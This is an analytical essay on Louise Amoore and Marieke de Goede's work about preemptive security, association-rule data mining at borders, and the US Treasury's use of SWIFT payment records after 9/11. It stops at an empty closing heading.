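# Louise Amoore and Marieke de Goede on financial surveillance and preemptive security after 9/11

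## The authors, the 9/11 Commission and the turn to risk management

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments in the United States and Europe began to search ordinary commercial records, such as bank transfers, airline bookings and card payments, for signs of terrorism. Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University, and Marieke de Goede, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, have written about this practice together since 2005. In their central joint paper, *Transactions after 9/11* (2008), subtitled "the banal face of the preemptive strike", they argue that mining such records is a form of violence in the war on terror, though few people recognise it as such. "War on terror" was the George W. Bush administration's name for its campaign after the attacks. Heng and McDonagh (2010) note in *After the 'War on Terror'* that the Obama administration told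 senior Pentagon staff in March 2009 to stop saying "Global War on Terror". The searches of commercial records continued after this change.

### The authors and their joint work

Amoore came to the subject through borders and de Goede through money. Amoore now directs a research centre at Durham University on how people interact with algorithms. The centre was one of three winners in a competition for grants of up to £10 million over ten years, according to the university's *Durham to launch Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life* (2025). Her own books are *The Politics of Possibility* (2013), on state security and border controls, and *Cloud Ethics* (2020), on how to hold AI systems to account.

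De Goede taught European Studies at Amsterdam before becoming professor of political science there in 2010, and she was dean of humanities from March 2022 to May 2026, according to the University of Amsterdam's page *Marieke de Goede*. She has since taken up a chair in the politics of security cultures. Her book *Speculative Security* (2012) is about the laws, treaties and private initiatives against terrorist financing. According to a review in *Society and Space*, its case studies range from data mining in banks to hawala, an informal way of sending money abroad that often depends on family ties.

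Their joint writings, in order, are these:

- Amoore and de Goede's *Governance, Risk and Dataveillance in the War on Terror* (2005), a journal article on risk models in finance and border control.
- *Transactions after 9/11* (2008), on how everyday transactions become grounds for security decisions.
- *Risk and the War on Terror* (2008), a book they edited and introduced. De Goede's own chapter is about terrorist financing, and Amoore's is about consulting and the "economies of the exception".
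- "Risky Geographies" (2011), an article on aid and enmity in Pakistan.
- A 2012 article with Mara Wesseling on SWIFT, the Belgium-based company that carries payment messages between banks worldwide.
- Amoore and de Goede's *Datawars* (2021), a five-page retrospective written for the twentieth anniversary of the attacks.

### A failure to connect the dots

Amoore and de Goede base much of their account of what followed the attacks on one passage in the 2004 report of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry. As they read it, the Commission speculated that officials could have stopped the attacks by connecting "information available in US government databases" with data on "characteristic travel patterns". On this view, the state already had the clues but had failed to "connect the dots", as people came to put it. If so, the remedy was more data and better ways of combining it.

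The diagnosis predated the Commission's report, and some of the people who made it had a commercial interest in it. Amoore's sole-authored article *Biometric borders* (2006) describes a February 2002 hearing at which a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked technology experts and management consultants how to fight terrorism with risk profiling. The conclusion was that the government should apply techniques that companies already used to classify people at the border. The consulting firm Accenture maintained that the events of 9/11 "could have been predicted and averted". Two years later the Department of Homeland Security chose an Accenture-led alliance as prime contractor for US VISIT, a US$10 billion project to restructure security at every American air, land and sea port of entry.

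A commercial interest does not make the diagnosis wrong, and there was a real difficulty behind it. The intelligence analyst Paul Pillar, quoted at length in Simon's (2012) student paper *Risk and Surveillance After 9/11*, wrote that intelligence services have to look for anyone who might commit terrorism in the future, not only proven terrorists. They therefore need some way of picking such people out of a crowd. Someone with no criminal record and no known associates may still have bought an air ticket. The Pentagon's Total Information Awareness project, among the most controversial of the period, was an attempt to do this on a very large scale by pooling data from many sources and looking for signs of an attack in preparation.

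The diagnosis relies on hindsight. Once investigators know the names of the nineteen hijackers, they can easily follow the trail of tickets and visas. Before the attacks, nothing distinguished that trail from those of millions of other travellers. The existence of the records therefore does not show that anyone could have known which ones to connect.

According to *Performing preemption* (2014), the Commission also found that the security services had used too little imagination. People discussed this finding at least as much as the first. The two reinforce each other, because an agency that acts on both will collect more records and consider a wider range of possible plots when reading them.

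### The preemptive strike and its banal face

The "preemptive strike" in the title of the 2008 article is a military term. An entry in the Dictionary of War explains that international law traditionally gave a state the right to strike first when it had warning or visible evidence of an imminent attack. The Bush administration loosened that condition in its National Security Strategy of September 2002, which said the United States would act against threats "before they are fully formed". The administration argued that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction, so the case for "anticipatory action" held even when nobody knew the time or place of the enemy's attack.

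This argument is a serious one, because if an attack could kill thousands and may come without warning, a government that waits for evidence is also taking a gamble. But the reasoning is hard to limit, since a lack of evidence, which used to count against a strike, can now count in favour of one. *Catastrophic Futures, Precarious Presents & Temporal Politics of (In)security*, published by E-International Relations, describes this reversal, in which uncertainty about what the threat is and when it will appear becomes the motive for acting. It is then difficult to say what finding would show that action was unnecessary.

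Amoore and de Goede use "preemption" to mean acting against a threat that is only possible, before there is evidence that it is taking shape. This differs from risk management in insurance, where insurers estimate probabilities from a record of frequent past events. Attacks on the scale of 9/11 are far too rare for that. In 2008 Amoore and de Goede wrote that the politics of preemption "draw on but go beyond" the established techniques of risk. McCulloch and Pickering (2009) take up this remark in *Pre Crime and Counter Terrorism*, where they discuss laws that punish people for crimes they have not yet committed.

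Preemption did not last long as official doctrine in Washington. Massumi (2025), in *Preemption Today*, finds that later presidents dropped it from their published security policy, but he argues that its logic continued in American military practice and spread into domestic affairs. Amoore and de Goede had pointed to a domestic version seventeen years earlier. They call it "banal" because it uses dull material such as card payments, travel data and supermarket purchases. Unlike a missile strike, a bank's decision to freeze an account because of a pattern in the payments does not make the news, and the customer may be the only person who notices. Amoore and de Goede do not mean that the effects are trivial, since the decisions they have in mind include arrest and deportation.

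They also say that a new kind of "exception" is emerging in these transactions. The term comes from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who used it for a situation in which the state suspends ordinary legal protection in the name of security. The obvious example is Guantánamo Bay, where the United States has held prisoners without trial since the invasion of Afghanistan. The exception that Amoore and de Goede describe is not confined to one site like this, and can reach people wherever they pay for something or book a flight. In principle it can affect anyone, though the paper *Securitizing the Future* adds, citing their work, that in practice such measures fall most consistently on people whom the authorities already regard as risky.

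"Exception" may not be the right word. Officials generally freeze assets and stop travellers under statutes and regulations, and using a power that a legislature has granted is not quite a suspension of law. Amoore and de Goede lean this way in their 2021 retrospective, where they write that acting on suspicion and association is no longer beyond the rule of law at all.

### Risk models in finance and at the border

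In 2005 Amoore and de Goede focused on risk; preemption became central to their argument later. They started from the claim that risk assessment was becoming the most important way for governments to make terrorist danger measurable and manageable. Mathematical models that businesses had used to price loans or detect stolen cards were moving into security policy.

The article draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used the word "government" for any activity that shapes how people behave, whoever carries it out. In this sense, a bank or an airline can govern people, as a state does. Scholars who follow Foucault treat risk as a way of thinking, in which somebody calculates a probable future and then intervenes in the present to control it. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck, by contrast, holds that modern society really does produce new hazards. Amoore and de Goede take the Foucauldian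 side. They challenge the claim that risks have multiplied, on which both the war on terror and the market in security products relied, and argue instead that society has changed how it understands its problems.

The argument explains a good deal about why consultants came to design a border, but less about how dangerous the world had become. A government that has just seen thousands of people die has reason to ask whether the threat has grown, and calling "risk" a way of looking at things doesn't answer that question.

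Their first case is the campaign against terrorist finance. Rules against money laundering already required banks to look for the proceeds of past crimes. After 2001, governments wanted the same scrutiny of financial data to help prevent future attacks. A bank clerk who suspects drug money can at least ask where it came from, but one looking for terrorist finance has to judge what somebody will do with the money.

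The second case, US VISIT, shows most clearly what Amoore and de Goede mean by dataveillance, which is watching people through the records their activities leave rather than observing them directly. The fullest account of the programme is in *Biometric borders*. Amoore writes that it linked more than twenty existing databases. These included fingerprints taken from foreign visitors, immigrants and asylum seekers, as well as airline passenger lists, records of foreign students and a watch list connected to Interpol. The system compared travellers with these records and graded them by how risky they seemed. Much of this could happen before they reached a border post, because travellers leave traces when they buy a ticket, apply for a visa or use a credit card. Accenture advertised the result as a "virtual border" that would make American border guards the last line of defence rather than the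 first.

The system appealed to the government because it would allow borders to be both open and safe. Business travellers and tourists could pass quickly while officers concentrated on the rest. To sort people this way, the system breaks each person into categories. Amoore's examples are "student", "muslim" and "woman".

The evidence for all this is mostly documentary. The article's bibliography lists speeches by Tom Ridge, the Secretary of Homeland Security, and by William Fox, who ran the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, along with Accenture's publicity, business and computing magazines, and academic studies of money laundering and migration. These sources are good evidence of what officials wanted and what contractors offered them, but much weaker evidence of what the systems did once they were running. For example, *Biometric borders* quotes an Accenture consultant promising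 a system that will check a passenger's associates and look for calls to Afghanistan, flying lessons or a purchase of 1,000 pounds of fertilizer. The remark comes from a *Business Week* article of December 2001, more than two years before Accenture won the US VISIT contract, so it is evidence of what the firm hoped to sell.

The authors' main conclusion from the two cases is that managing risk in this way moves it around without removing it. The confident traveller with a tidy record gains speed and certainty. Somebody whose record looks odd, or whose name resembles one on a list, faces a new risk of detention or deportation, which nobody calculates. The authors argue that this risk falls on marginal groups. On the financial side, works in their bibliography suggest who these might be: refugees who send money home, money dealers in Kabul, and people in South Africa with poor access to banks.

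On the border, Amoore cites an April 2004 letter in which the American Civil Liberties Union and other civil liberties and immigrant groups warned the Department of Homeland Security of the "enormous potential for error" in US VISIT and asked how a person could challenge a false match. She also mentions an elderly Haitian clergyman who died in the department's custody that year, after which immigrant groups questioned the programme's procedures. Neither example establishes that risk had shifted onto particular groups, since the letter is about what might go wrong and Amoore does not say that a database match led to the clergyman's detention. Stronger evidence would be how often the system wrongly flagged people from each group.

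Amoore and de Goede also conclude, more cautiously, that the effectiveness of the risk-based approach in the war on terror is "questionable". *European measures to combat terrorist financing*, a working paper from September 2005, likewise questions whether financial surveillance is an effective way to counter terrorism. These doubts were reasonable at the time, when the programmes were new and their results largely secret, but they did not show that the approach was ineffective. Amoore and de Goede's claim about marginal groups does not depend on them, because a system could catch real terrorists and still harm innocent migrants through its mistakes. Even good evidence that the models worked would therefore answer only one of their two criticisms.

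## How an ordinary transaction becomes grounds for suspicion

By 2008 Amoore and de Goede had narrowed their interest from risk models in general to one data-mining technique, the association rule, which takes the form "if A and B, then C". An analyst draws the rule from items that occur together in records, without claiming that one causes the other. A shop might use one to guess that customers who buy bread and butter will also want milk. In *Transactions after 9/11* Amoore and de Goede argue that governments had begun to decide whom to stop in much the same way.

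### The argument of the 2008 article

The argument starts from the belief that officials failed to piece together the available information before 9/11. Governments that hold this belief collect more everyday records and mine them for connections. Officials then use traces of people's habits and past behaviour as grounds to freeze their assets, stop and search them, arrest them or deport them.

The article's abstract uses "dots" and "association rules" interchangeably, but the argument is easier to follow if we distinguish them. A dot is a single record, such as a cash payment for an airline ticket, and a rule links it to other dots. Most cash payments are innocent and wouldn't attract attention on their own, so the suspicion comes from the rule. A traveller who doesn't know the rule can't tell which purchases will raise suspicion.

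Amoore and de Goede call the result another "spatiality of exception" because this kind of exception has no fixed location. A rule about airline tickets takes effect at whichever desk the passenger reaches, and a frozen account stops working at every cash machine at once.

De Goede later studied asset freezing on her own. In *Blacklisting and the ban* she treats the listing of suspected terrorists as a form of banishment that also redraws the line around what counts as a normal life. In *The politics of preemption and the War on Terror in Europe* she finds that the European Union led the world in freezing assets, retaining data and criminalizing support for terrorism, although people often thought of Europe as a critic of preemption. A blacklist doesn't fit the 2008 argument well, though, because it names particular people, so a bank can freeze their accounts without any association rule.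 The argument needs cases in which a pattern in the records came before the name.

### How association rules work

Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993), in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, wanted to help shops decide what to put on sale and how to arrange their shelves. Bar codes had recently made it possible to store the contents of each customer's basket, where shops had previously kept only total sales. The three computer scientists described an algorithm that searches the baskets for rules, and they measured each rule by two numbers:

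- **Support** is the share of all records that contain every item in the rule: (records with A, B and C) ÷ (all records).
- **Confidence** is the share of the records with A and B that also contain C: (records with A, B and C) ÷ (records with A and B).

Their example of a rule is that 90% of transactions with bread and butter also include milk. In a shop with 1,000 receipts, bread and butter might appear together on 200, of which 180 also list milk. The support is then 180 ÷ 1,000, or 18%, and the confidence is 180 ÷ 200, or 90%. Whether 90% is impressive depends on how many people buy milk anyway. If milk is on 600 of the 1,000 receipts, bread and butter raise the chance of it from 60% to 90%. Only 180 of the 600 receipts with milk, or 30%, also list bread and butter.

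The hard part is the number of combinations. A shop with *m* products has 2^*m* possible sets of items, and *m* can easily be more than 1,000. The algorithm therefore starts with small sets and builds up to larger ones. If few customers buy sausages and mustard together, at most that many buy sausages, mustard and bagels, so the algorithm can skip the larger set. The user chooses a minimum level of support, and the algorithm discards every set below it and calculates confidence only for the rest.

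A minimum level of support suits a shop, which has little reason to care about a combination that only three customers bought, but it suits counter-terrorism badly. Suppose that 100 of a bank's 10 million customers are plotting an attack. Any rule that ends in "plotter" then has a support of at most 0.001%, and a search with a shop's settings would discard it. An analyst can lower the threshold, but Agrawal and colleagues treat support as corresponding to statistical significance, and at very low levels the search will turn up a great many coincidences. More basically, the bank doesn't know who the plotters are, so its records have no entry for "plotter" in the way that a shop's receipt has one for milk.

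### The move from retail to homeland security

In her solo 2009 article *Algorithmic War*, Amoore traces the technique to a lunch in the summer of 1992. Rakesh Agrawal, then a researcher at IBM, met a senior executive of the British retailer Marks & Spencer and proposed that the company use its sales data to make strategic decisions. The 1993 paper came out of that meeting and of later work with Wal-Mart.

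After the attacks, IBM saw a new market for these techniques in security. Five months later, one of its managers told a congressional hearing that "our enemies are hiding in open and available information". Amoore writes that by 2004 Agrawal and the IBM team were leading the export of these techniques to security, and she cites the proceedings of a workshop on mathematics and homeland security. But the workshop took place on 26 and 27 April 2002, less than eight months after the attacks, as Wildstrom (2002) reported in *Enlisting Math to Defend the Homeland*. Howard Schmidt, who advised President Bush on protecting infrastructure, told Wildstrom that the e-mailed invitation had at first looked like a joke.

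James Schatz, who headed mathematics research at the National Security Agency, chaired the session on data mining. The transcript of Schatz's *Introduction by Session Chair* also contains a talk by the Stanford statistician Jerry Friedman, who was much less hopeful about data mining than the politicians and journalists he quoted. Friedman said it had worked best in commerce, where companies used it to spot stolen cards or customers about to change phone company. He thought security problems were similar but much harder, because they involved searching more data for fewer people. Terrorists would also know that somebody was watching and would change their behaviour. They might even pretend to plan attacks repeatedly, until officials learned to ignore the warnings as people ignore car alarms.

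Amoore argues that data mining hides political difficulty, and even violence, behind an "apparently neutral and glossy techno-science". Friedman's talk complicates that picture, because in it an expert told a government audience that the task probably exceeded the state of the art. The warning doesn't seem to have lowered expectations much. By August 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security* (2008), data mining had become a key feature of many homeland security programmes.

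In the 1993 paper, the algorithm finds the rules from the data, without anyone specifying that mustard goes with sausages. But Amoore and de Goede quote Agrawal as saying that characteristics such as "financial support, Islamic leaders" would be "written into the rules". If so, someone had decided in advance which characteristics made a person suspect. This is better evidence for Amoore and de Goede's concern about discrimination than anything in the mathematics.

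Supermarkets seem to have contributed the method more than the data. Looking back in 2021, Amoore and de Goede listed bank transactions, airline passenger lists and welfare records as sources of intelligence, but not supermarket purchases.

### What a border rule looks like

The most concrete account of these rules comes from Amoore (2011), in *Data derivatives*. This is also her own work, although it came out of a research project with de Goede. She draws on interviews with designers and officials of e-Borders, a British programme that gave a risk score or flag to people entering or leaving the country. She suggests that its rules may read like this:

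- If a traveller has been to Pakistan and stayed more than three months, and a third party paid for the flight, flag and detain.
- If a traveller paid cash and chose a particular meal on a particular route, carry out a second search.
- If one credit card paid for two tickets and the passengers are not sitting together, ask certain questions.

These rules illustrate the form, and Amoore doesn't present them as copies of rules in use. Unlike the milk rule, they include an instruction, "detain", that somebody has attached to the pattern and that a computer couldn't find in past bookings. Nobody can work out the confidence of such a rule unless officers record what they found when they stopped people.

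The designers relied heavily on officers' judgement. They held a "rapid fire Q & A", as one of them called it, with immigration, customs, police and counter-terrorism staff about, for example, the right age range for "the drug mules route". One e-Borders official described a customs officer who could tell from a cash fare for a long journey through several seaports that the passenger was a sailor going home at the end of a contract. The designers wanted to automate that intuition. After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair asked them to extend the trial system to flights between Pakistan and London. According to Amoore, "the British citizen of Pakistani origin" then became a new person of interest in the rules.

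An officer's experience can clear the sailor, but officers also have prejudices. Once a prejudice is in the software, the guard at the desk sees only a flag. Amoore calls this flag a "data derivative" because it can circulate without the records behind it, much as a financial derivative lets traders gain or lose on an asset without owning it. She argues that privacy rules largely miss this. Disputes over European passenger data reduced the number of fields sent to the United States from 34 to 19, and Canada's privacy commissioner ruled out the use of meal choices, but officials could still draw inferences from what was left. Amoore goes too far when she adds that, in a sense, it no longer matters precisely what the authorities may collect, since a rule based on meal choices can't run without a record of them.

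### False alarms

A familiar objection to such systems is that most of the people they flag will be innocent. Suppose the same hypothetical bank, with 10 million customers and 100 plotters, has a rule that catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everybody else. These percentages are also made up, and a real rule would be very unlikely to do so well.

- Correct flags: 100 × 0.99 = 99
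- Wrong flags: 9,999,900 × 0.001 = about 10,000

So about 10,100 customers get a flag, and roughly one in a hundred of them is a plotter. In the terms of the 1993 paper, the rule "if flagged, then plotter" has a confidence of about 1%. The direction of the rule matters, as it did with the milk, because the reverse rule, "if plotter, then flagged", has a confidence of 99%.

Supporters of data mining can fairly reply that the bank's chance of picking a plotter at random was one in 100,000, so the rule has improved the odds about a thousandfold. That may make it well worth having an analyst spend ten minutes on each flagged file, but freezing every flagged account would harm about 10,000 innocent people. People who argue about whether data mining "works" often don't specify which of these uses they mean. *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* similarly argues that confusion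 about what counts as a security application is a large source of misunderstandings about effectiveness.

The odds are also better when a search starts from a known suspect. In a 2006 article that Amoore quotes, the Secretary of Homeland Security, Michael Chertoff, recalled that investigators had used card and telephone records after the attacks to identify people with links to the hijackers. He thought it would be better to find such links before a hijacker boarded a plane. This kind of search traces the contacts of particular people, whereas an association rule flags anyone who fits a pattern. Amoore and de Goede treat both as forms of guilt by association. Both can harm innocent people, but the base-rate problem is much worse in a search of 10 million customers than in a search of one suspect's contacts.

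Amoore's own criticism, in 2011, is that pointing out the system's mistakes is no longer enough, because its designers learn from them. One rule flagged one-way tickets that a third party had bought less than five days before travel. It produced clusters of false alarms on ski routes, because insurers buy such tickets to fly injured skiers home. The designers then adjusted the rule to account for particular flight routes. Amoore concludes that false alarms "can never be errors" in the system's own terms, since each one helps the designers refine their picture of normal travel. Passengers who raise no alarm also help them refine it. Drawing on the historian of science Lorraine Daston's distinction between precision and accuracy, she argues that designers can keep making a model more precise without making it match the world any better.

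The skiers are an imperfect example of this. The designers changed the rule because it was flagging people with broken legs, so they did care whether it matched the world. One could see this as ordinary, welcome debugging. But the story also shows how one-sided the learning is. Designers have thousands of false alarms to study but almost no real plotters, and they will rarely hear about a plotter whom the rule missed. A terrorist who found out about an exemption for ski routes might also exploit it, the kind of adaptation Friedman had warned of.

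Amoore's claim is more convincing about the whole programme than about a single rule. After the attempt to bomb a transatlantic flight on 25 December 2009, she writes, people blamed a failure to "join up the dots" in passenger data, although the suspect's name was already on a watchlist and a simple name check might have been enough. If a false alarm is a reason to refine the rules and a missed attacker is a reason to do more data mining, it's hard to think of a result that would count against the approach. The accuracy objection still matters, though Amoore comes close to suggesting that it is obsolete. What the designers learn from false alarms doesn't help the hypothetical bank's wrongly flagged customers, and a government still needs to know how many people a rule wrongly flags before it can decide whether the rule is worth keeping.

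### Is a data search violent?

The abstract of the 2008 article ends by calling these developments "a relatively unacknowledged violence". Amoore defends this kind of language most fully in *Algorithmic War*. She argues that data mining depends on the same division as war, between people to protect and people to fear, rather than simply militarising society. Following the political theorist Michael Shapiro, she calls this division an "architecture of enmity". A government draws such lines before it goes to war abroad, and data mining draws them at home between safe and risky travellers.

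Two arguments support the stronger words. "Strike" captures a similarity in reasoning, because a preemptive attack and a border flag both lead the state to act against somebody for something that may never happen. The flag is also backed by physical force. Officers detain or deport people whether or not they consent, and if a database search picked out the person, the search was the first step in that use of force, much as aiming is part of shooting.

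On the other hand, the words "violence" and "war" are too broad. In a system that checks every payment, nearly all the searches lead to nothing. If every search is violent, then "violence" no longer distinguishes a customer whose payment raised no alarm from a man in a detention cell. Amoore relies on Foucault's idea that political power carries on a "silent war" through institutions, economic inequalities and even language. By that standard a school or a tax office could be at war too, so we learn little about data mining in particular.

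The word "strike" has a similar weakness. Anderson (2010) observes that acting in advance is an ordinary part of life in liberal democracies, and mentions culling birds to prevent avian flu and carbon trading to limit climate change alongside the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. This observation could support a criticism of Amoore and de Goede, though Anderson doesn't offer it as one. If so many policies involve acting early, acting early can't be what makes something a strike. A mistaken flag also differs from a missile strike because officials can withdraw it.

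Some evidence connects data to literal violence. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Death by Data*, analyses the American use of metadata and location algorithms as a form of state violence. In their 2021 retrospective, Amoore and de Goede describe two Somali nomads who lost relatives and limbs in American drone attacks in 2014 and sued the Dutch state for complicity. Dutch marines had served in a European anti-piracy mission that collected phone and location data, and the United States is suspected of using these data to choose targets. No court had examined the claim when Amoore and de Goede wrote. Even if true, it concerns phones and movements, so it only indirectly supports what they said in 2008 about payments and purchases.

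Amoore also points out that Raytheon, which won the £650 million e-Borders contract in November 2007, makes weapons. This is a reason to look at who profits from both kinds of work, but selling weapons doesn't make a company's databases violent. The word "violent" is accurate for a deportation that began with a flag, arguable for a frozen account that leaves somebody unable to buy food, and misleading for a search that leads to no action.

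## What the US Treasury does with SWIFT records

Amoore and de Goede's clearest examples of association rules come from border control. The main payments programme they studied is the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP), under which the US Treasury has obtained and searched SWIFT messages since shortly after 9/11. The programme only partly fits their 2008 argument. The Treasury collects the payment records of large numbers of people whom nobody suspects, but its analysts search them for particular suspects, and since 2010 an agreement with the European Union has barred them from mining the data for patterns.

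### From secret orders to an international agreement

A group of international banks founded SWIFT in 1973. It carries the payment messages for almost every international transfer in the regular banking system but doesn't move the money itself. According to *The International Dimension of the SWIFT Affair*, the CIA and the Treasury asked for access to its records after the bombing of two American embassies in East Africa in 1998. SWIFT refused, saying that the banks involved could supply the records more efficiently, that it had no means of searching its own traffic, and that it kept messages for only 124 days.

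After 9/11 the CIA wanted to monitor the SWIFT network covertly, while the Treasury wanted a legal basis. The Treasury prevailed, and within weeks it was sending SWIFT subpoenas (orders to hand over records) that no judge reviewed. The subpoenas could reach SWIFT, a Belgian company, because one of its two data centres was in Virginia, and both centres processed every message. Subpoenas usually cover particular accounts or transactions, but each of these covered millions of messages. SWIFT later acknowledged that the first searches took in its whole database for a certain period.

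Some of SWIFT's managers had expected a temporary arrangement. In 2002 they asked for an independent audit, and the Treasury gave the job to Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor that had also worked on Total Information Awareness. In late 2003 SWIFT considered pulling out. Its executives then met Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and FBI director Robert Mueller in Washington, and agreed to continue in return for further assurances. From April 2004 two SWIFT officials could attend searches, but they had no access to the search software or the results.

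American newspapers exposed the programme in June 2006. That September the Belgian Privacy Commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian and European law. The commission reversed this finding in December 2008, mainly because SWIFT had since done much more to protect its customers' data.

On 1 January 2010 SWIFT divided its traffic between a European and an American zone, so the Treasury could no longer get all the records it wanted from SWIFT's data center in Virginia and needed an agreement with the European Union. The European Parliament rejected a first version but consented to a revised one on 8 July 2010, which has been in force since 1 August 2010.

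### How a payment message becomes a lead

European and American officials review the agreement together every few years. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), which covers the sixth review, describes in some detail what happens to the data.

Suppose a shopkeeper in Brussels pays a supplier in Istanbul, and her bank sends a SWIFT message. Each month the Treasury asks SWIFT for certain types of message connected with certain regions. A copy of the request goes to Europol, the EU's police agency, which has to confirm that the Treasury has drawn it as narrowly as possible. Europol takes two days on average and never sees the messages. Once it approves, SWIFT must hand over every message that matches, regardless of whom it names. If the request covers Turkey and the shopkeeper's type of message, the record of her payment goes into a Treasury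 database. The Treasury uses only 17% of SWIFT's message types, and it doesn't receive transfers made through the Single European Payments Area.

An analyst must enter the existing information that links the subject to terrorism before the system will search this database. The system aborts any search that could return more than 10,000 leads. Overseers review every search, either as it happens or within one working day, and can block it. SWIFT employs most of them, and the European Commission appoints one. If the supplier in Istanbul is under investigation, the shopkeeper's payment may well come up, but the analyst will most likely look at it for a few seconds and close it.

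If the payment seems relevant, the analyst summarises it as a lead, which the Treasury can pass to investigators in the United States or abroad. Prosecutors can't use a lead directly in a criminal trial, so investigators have to find other evidence of the same facts. The Treasury tells Europol when a report contains TFTP information, but generally doesn't mention the programme in reports to other foreign agencies.

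The Treasury must delete SWIFT messages within five years unless an analyst has extracted them. Opening a message for even a few seconds counts as extracting it, and the Treasury may then keep the message for as long as an investigation needs it. The reviewers received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes extracted messages, and it identified none for deletion during the three years under review. It was working on software that would apply the five-year rule to extracted messages that had not been used.

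### What the reviewers could check

The sixth review covered December 2018 to November 2021. Its main figures are these:

- Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches, or 828 a month, compared with 1,115 a month in the previous period. Staff shortages during the pandemic explain part of the fall.
- The overseers queried 697 searches, mostly as routine audits, and blocked 114.
- European authorities asked for 508 searches, of which 202 returned nothing.
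- The Treasury sent 47,845 leads in reply to European requests and another 10,884 without being asked.

The European Commission was satisfied overall with the safeguards. Its team examined 20 searches from the logs and found no breach, though the Treasury withheld some details because of continuing investigations. A sample of 20 can rule out widespread abuse but not occasional abuse. If 1% of the searches, about 300, had been breaches, a random sample of 20 would still have contained none about 82% of the time (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82).

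The overseers are the stronger check because they look at every search. They blocked only 0.38% of searches, which could mean either that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient. About half of the blocked searches had terms that were too broad or contained a slip, such as a misspelt name or two transposed digits in an account number. The other half were for people too far removed from anyone with a link to terrorism, so the overseers also stopped some analysts from searching for people they had no valid reason to search for.

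European police faced the same requirement. According to the report's main text, the Treasury answered all 508 of their requests. But in its written replies, printed in an annex, the Treasury said that it processed 464 and could not process the other 44 without more information about the link to terrorism. The 202 empty results are therefore about 44% of the searches it carried out. An empty result may still help an investigator, for example by suggesting that a suspect avoids banks.

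The agreement requires reviewers to consider how many messages analysts have opened. When the Commission asked for this number, the Treasury gave the number of searches instead, and the Commission accepted that as the most practical measure. The Treasury also keeps secret how many messages it receives from SWIFT, and has said only that the number rose slightly. It argues that detailed figures would help terrorists work out which kinds of payment to avoid. This concern is reasonable, but without the figures outsiders cannot judge whether the collection is proportionate to the 29,807 searches it served.

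The figures for leads do not measure success either. A lead is one transaction, and each European request that returned anything produced 183 of them on average. The Commission prefers to cite cases. EU Reporter's *#SecurityUnion* lists the attacks in Stockholm, Barcelona and Turku among those where leads from 2016 to 2018 helped advance investigations. The sixth review adds Operation Ring, a Spanish investigation of a network that sent money to the Islamic State in Syria, in which TFTP data helped identify people who financed it.

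These examples are good evidence that the programme sometimes helps, but not of how often, because officials chose them and the agencies that receive leads seldom report back. The Treasury sent 262 replies containing leads in response to European requests, and heard through Europol that 15 of them included significant leads. It doesn't track whether leads contribute to convictions. Nobody can therefore calculate from these figures how many of the 58,729 leads sent to Europe concerned people who had anything to do with terrorism.

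### Targeted search or data mining?

Defenders of the programme emphasise the controls on searching. Leonard Schrank, SWIFT's chief executive until 2007, and Juan Zarate, a former American security official, described the use of the data as "legal, limited, targeted, overseen and audited" in an article quoted at length in emptywheel's hostile blog post *SWIFT*. The agreement also supported their case. Article 5(3), as the European Commission paraphrases it, excludes data mining and any other "algorithmic or automated profiling or computer filtering". The Treasury told the reviewers that its system makes such methods impossible because every search has to concern an individual with an existing link to terrorism.

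Much of the criticism concerns an earlier stage, when the messages leave SWIFT. In November 2010 Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, which then oversaw the agency's handling of personal data, inspected the first four American requests. The inspectors reported in 2011 that the requests were almost identical and too abstract for anyone to verify properly whether they met the agreement's conditions. Treasury officials had also given certain Europol staff information orally, on condition that they took no notes. This information had influenced Europol's decision every time, and the inspectors couldn't find out what it was. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said of the other EU institutions that "our trust has been betrayed".

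emptywheel goes further and claims that the requests themselves were oral, which made the programme impossible to audit. The passage quoted in the post doesn't support this. The Treasury made its requests in writing and supplemented them orally, and the inspectors were writing about requests for bulk data, not about analysts' searches. Still, the finding was serious, because Europol's check was the main European control on how much data crossed the Atlantic.

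The requests have since become much more detailed, averaging 136 pages each between 2018 and 2021. The Treasury sometimes changed their scope. For example, it added three jurisdictions because of racially or ethnically motivated extremism and removed three others that had produced less of value. Yet after an inspection in February 2019, Europol was still working to make changes from one month's request to the next more visible. It has never found that a request failed to meet the conditions. Europol is also an awkward choice to review the requests, because it relies on the results, receiving almost half of all leads, and so has little reason to refuse the data.

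The two sides are therefore mostly right about different stages. The search is targeted, as far as one can tell from the logs and the overseers, but the transfer is not targeted in any ordinary sense. It takes in everyone who sends a specified type of message to or from a specified region, and Schrank and Zarate themselves wrote that the Treasury had obtained "large amounts" of data.

Even a targeted search can spread to many people. If a suspect has exchanged payments with 50 people, and each of them with 50 others, an analyst who follows the payments for two steps reaches up to 2,500 people. Investigators call this link analysis, and it is part of what makes the TFTP useful to them. In its report, the Commission credits the programme with mapping terrorist networks and identifying "previously unknown" operatives and financial supporters. Overseers have blocked searches because the person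 was too remote from terrorism, which suggests that they do limit how far searches can spread, though the report doesn't specify how many steps they allow.

Link analysis can draw in a landlord or a cousin who knows nothing, but unlike an association rule, it starts from a known suspect, as the search for the hijackers' contacts did. Nothing in the published account of the TFTP suggests that an unusual pattern of payments alone would make the shopkeeper in Brussels a suspect. The monthly requests do sort payments by risk, because the Treasury chooses regions where it thinks terrorism is most likely. This resembles the risk models of the 2005 article more closely, but it leads the Treasury to store a message and doesn't make the sender a suspect.

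Amoore and de Goede published their 2008 article two years before the agreement banned data mining. American officials already insisted that they did no "data mining" or "fishing", but they never defined either term. According to *The International Dimension of the SWIFT Affair*, the Washington Post and the Belgian Privacy Commission both thought that the very broad searches just after 9/11 could have included data mining. The association-rule account may therefore describe the programme's first months, but the published evidence is against it for the years since 2010. The ban applies to the Treasury's database, though, and once a lead has left it, the published safeguards restrict what investigators may use it for and whom they may give it to, but not how they analyse it.

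### The argument beyond privacy

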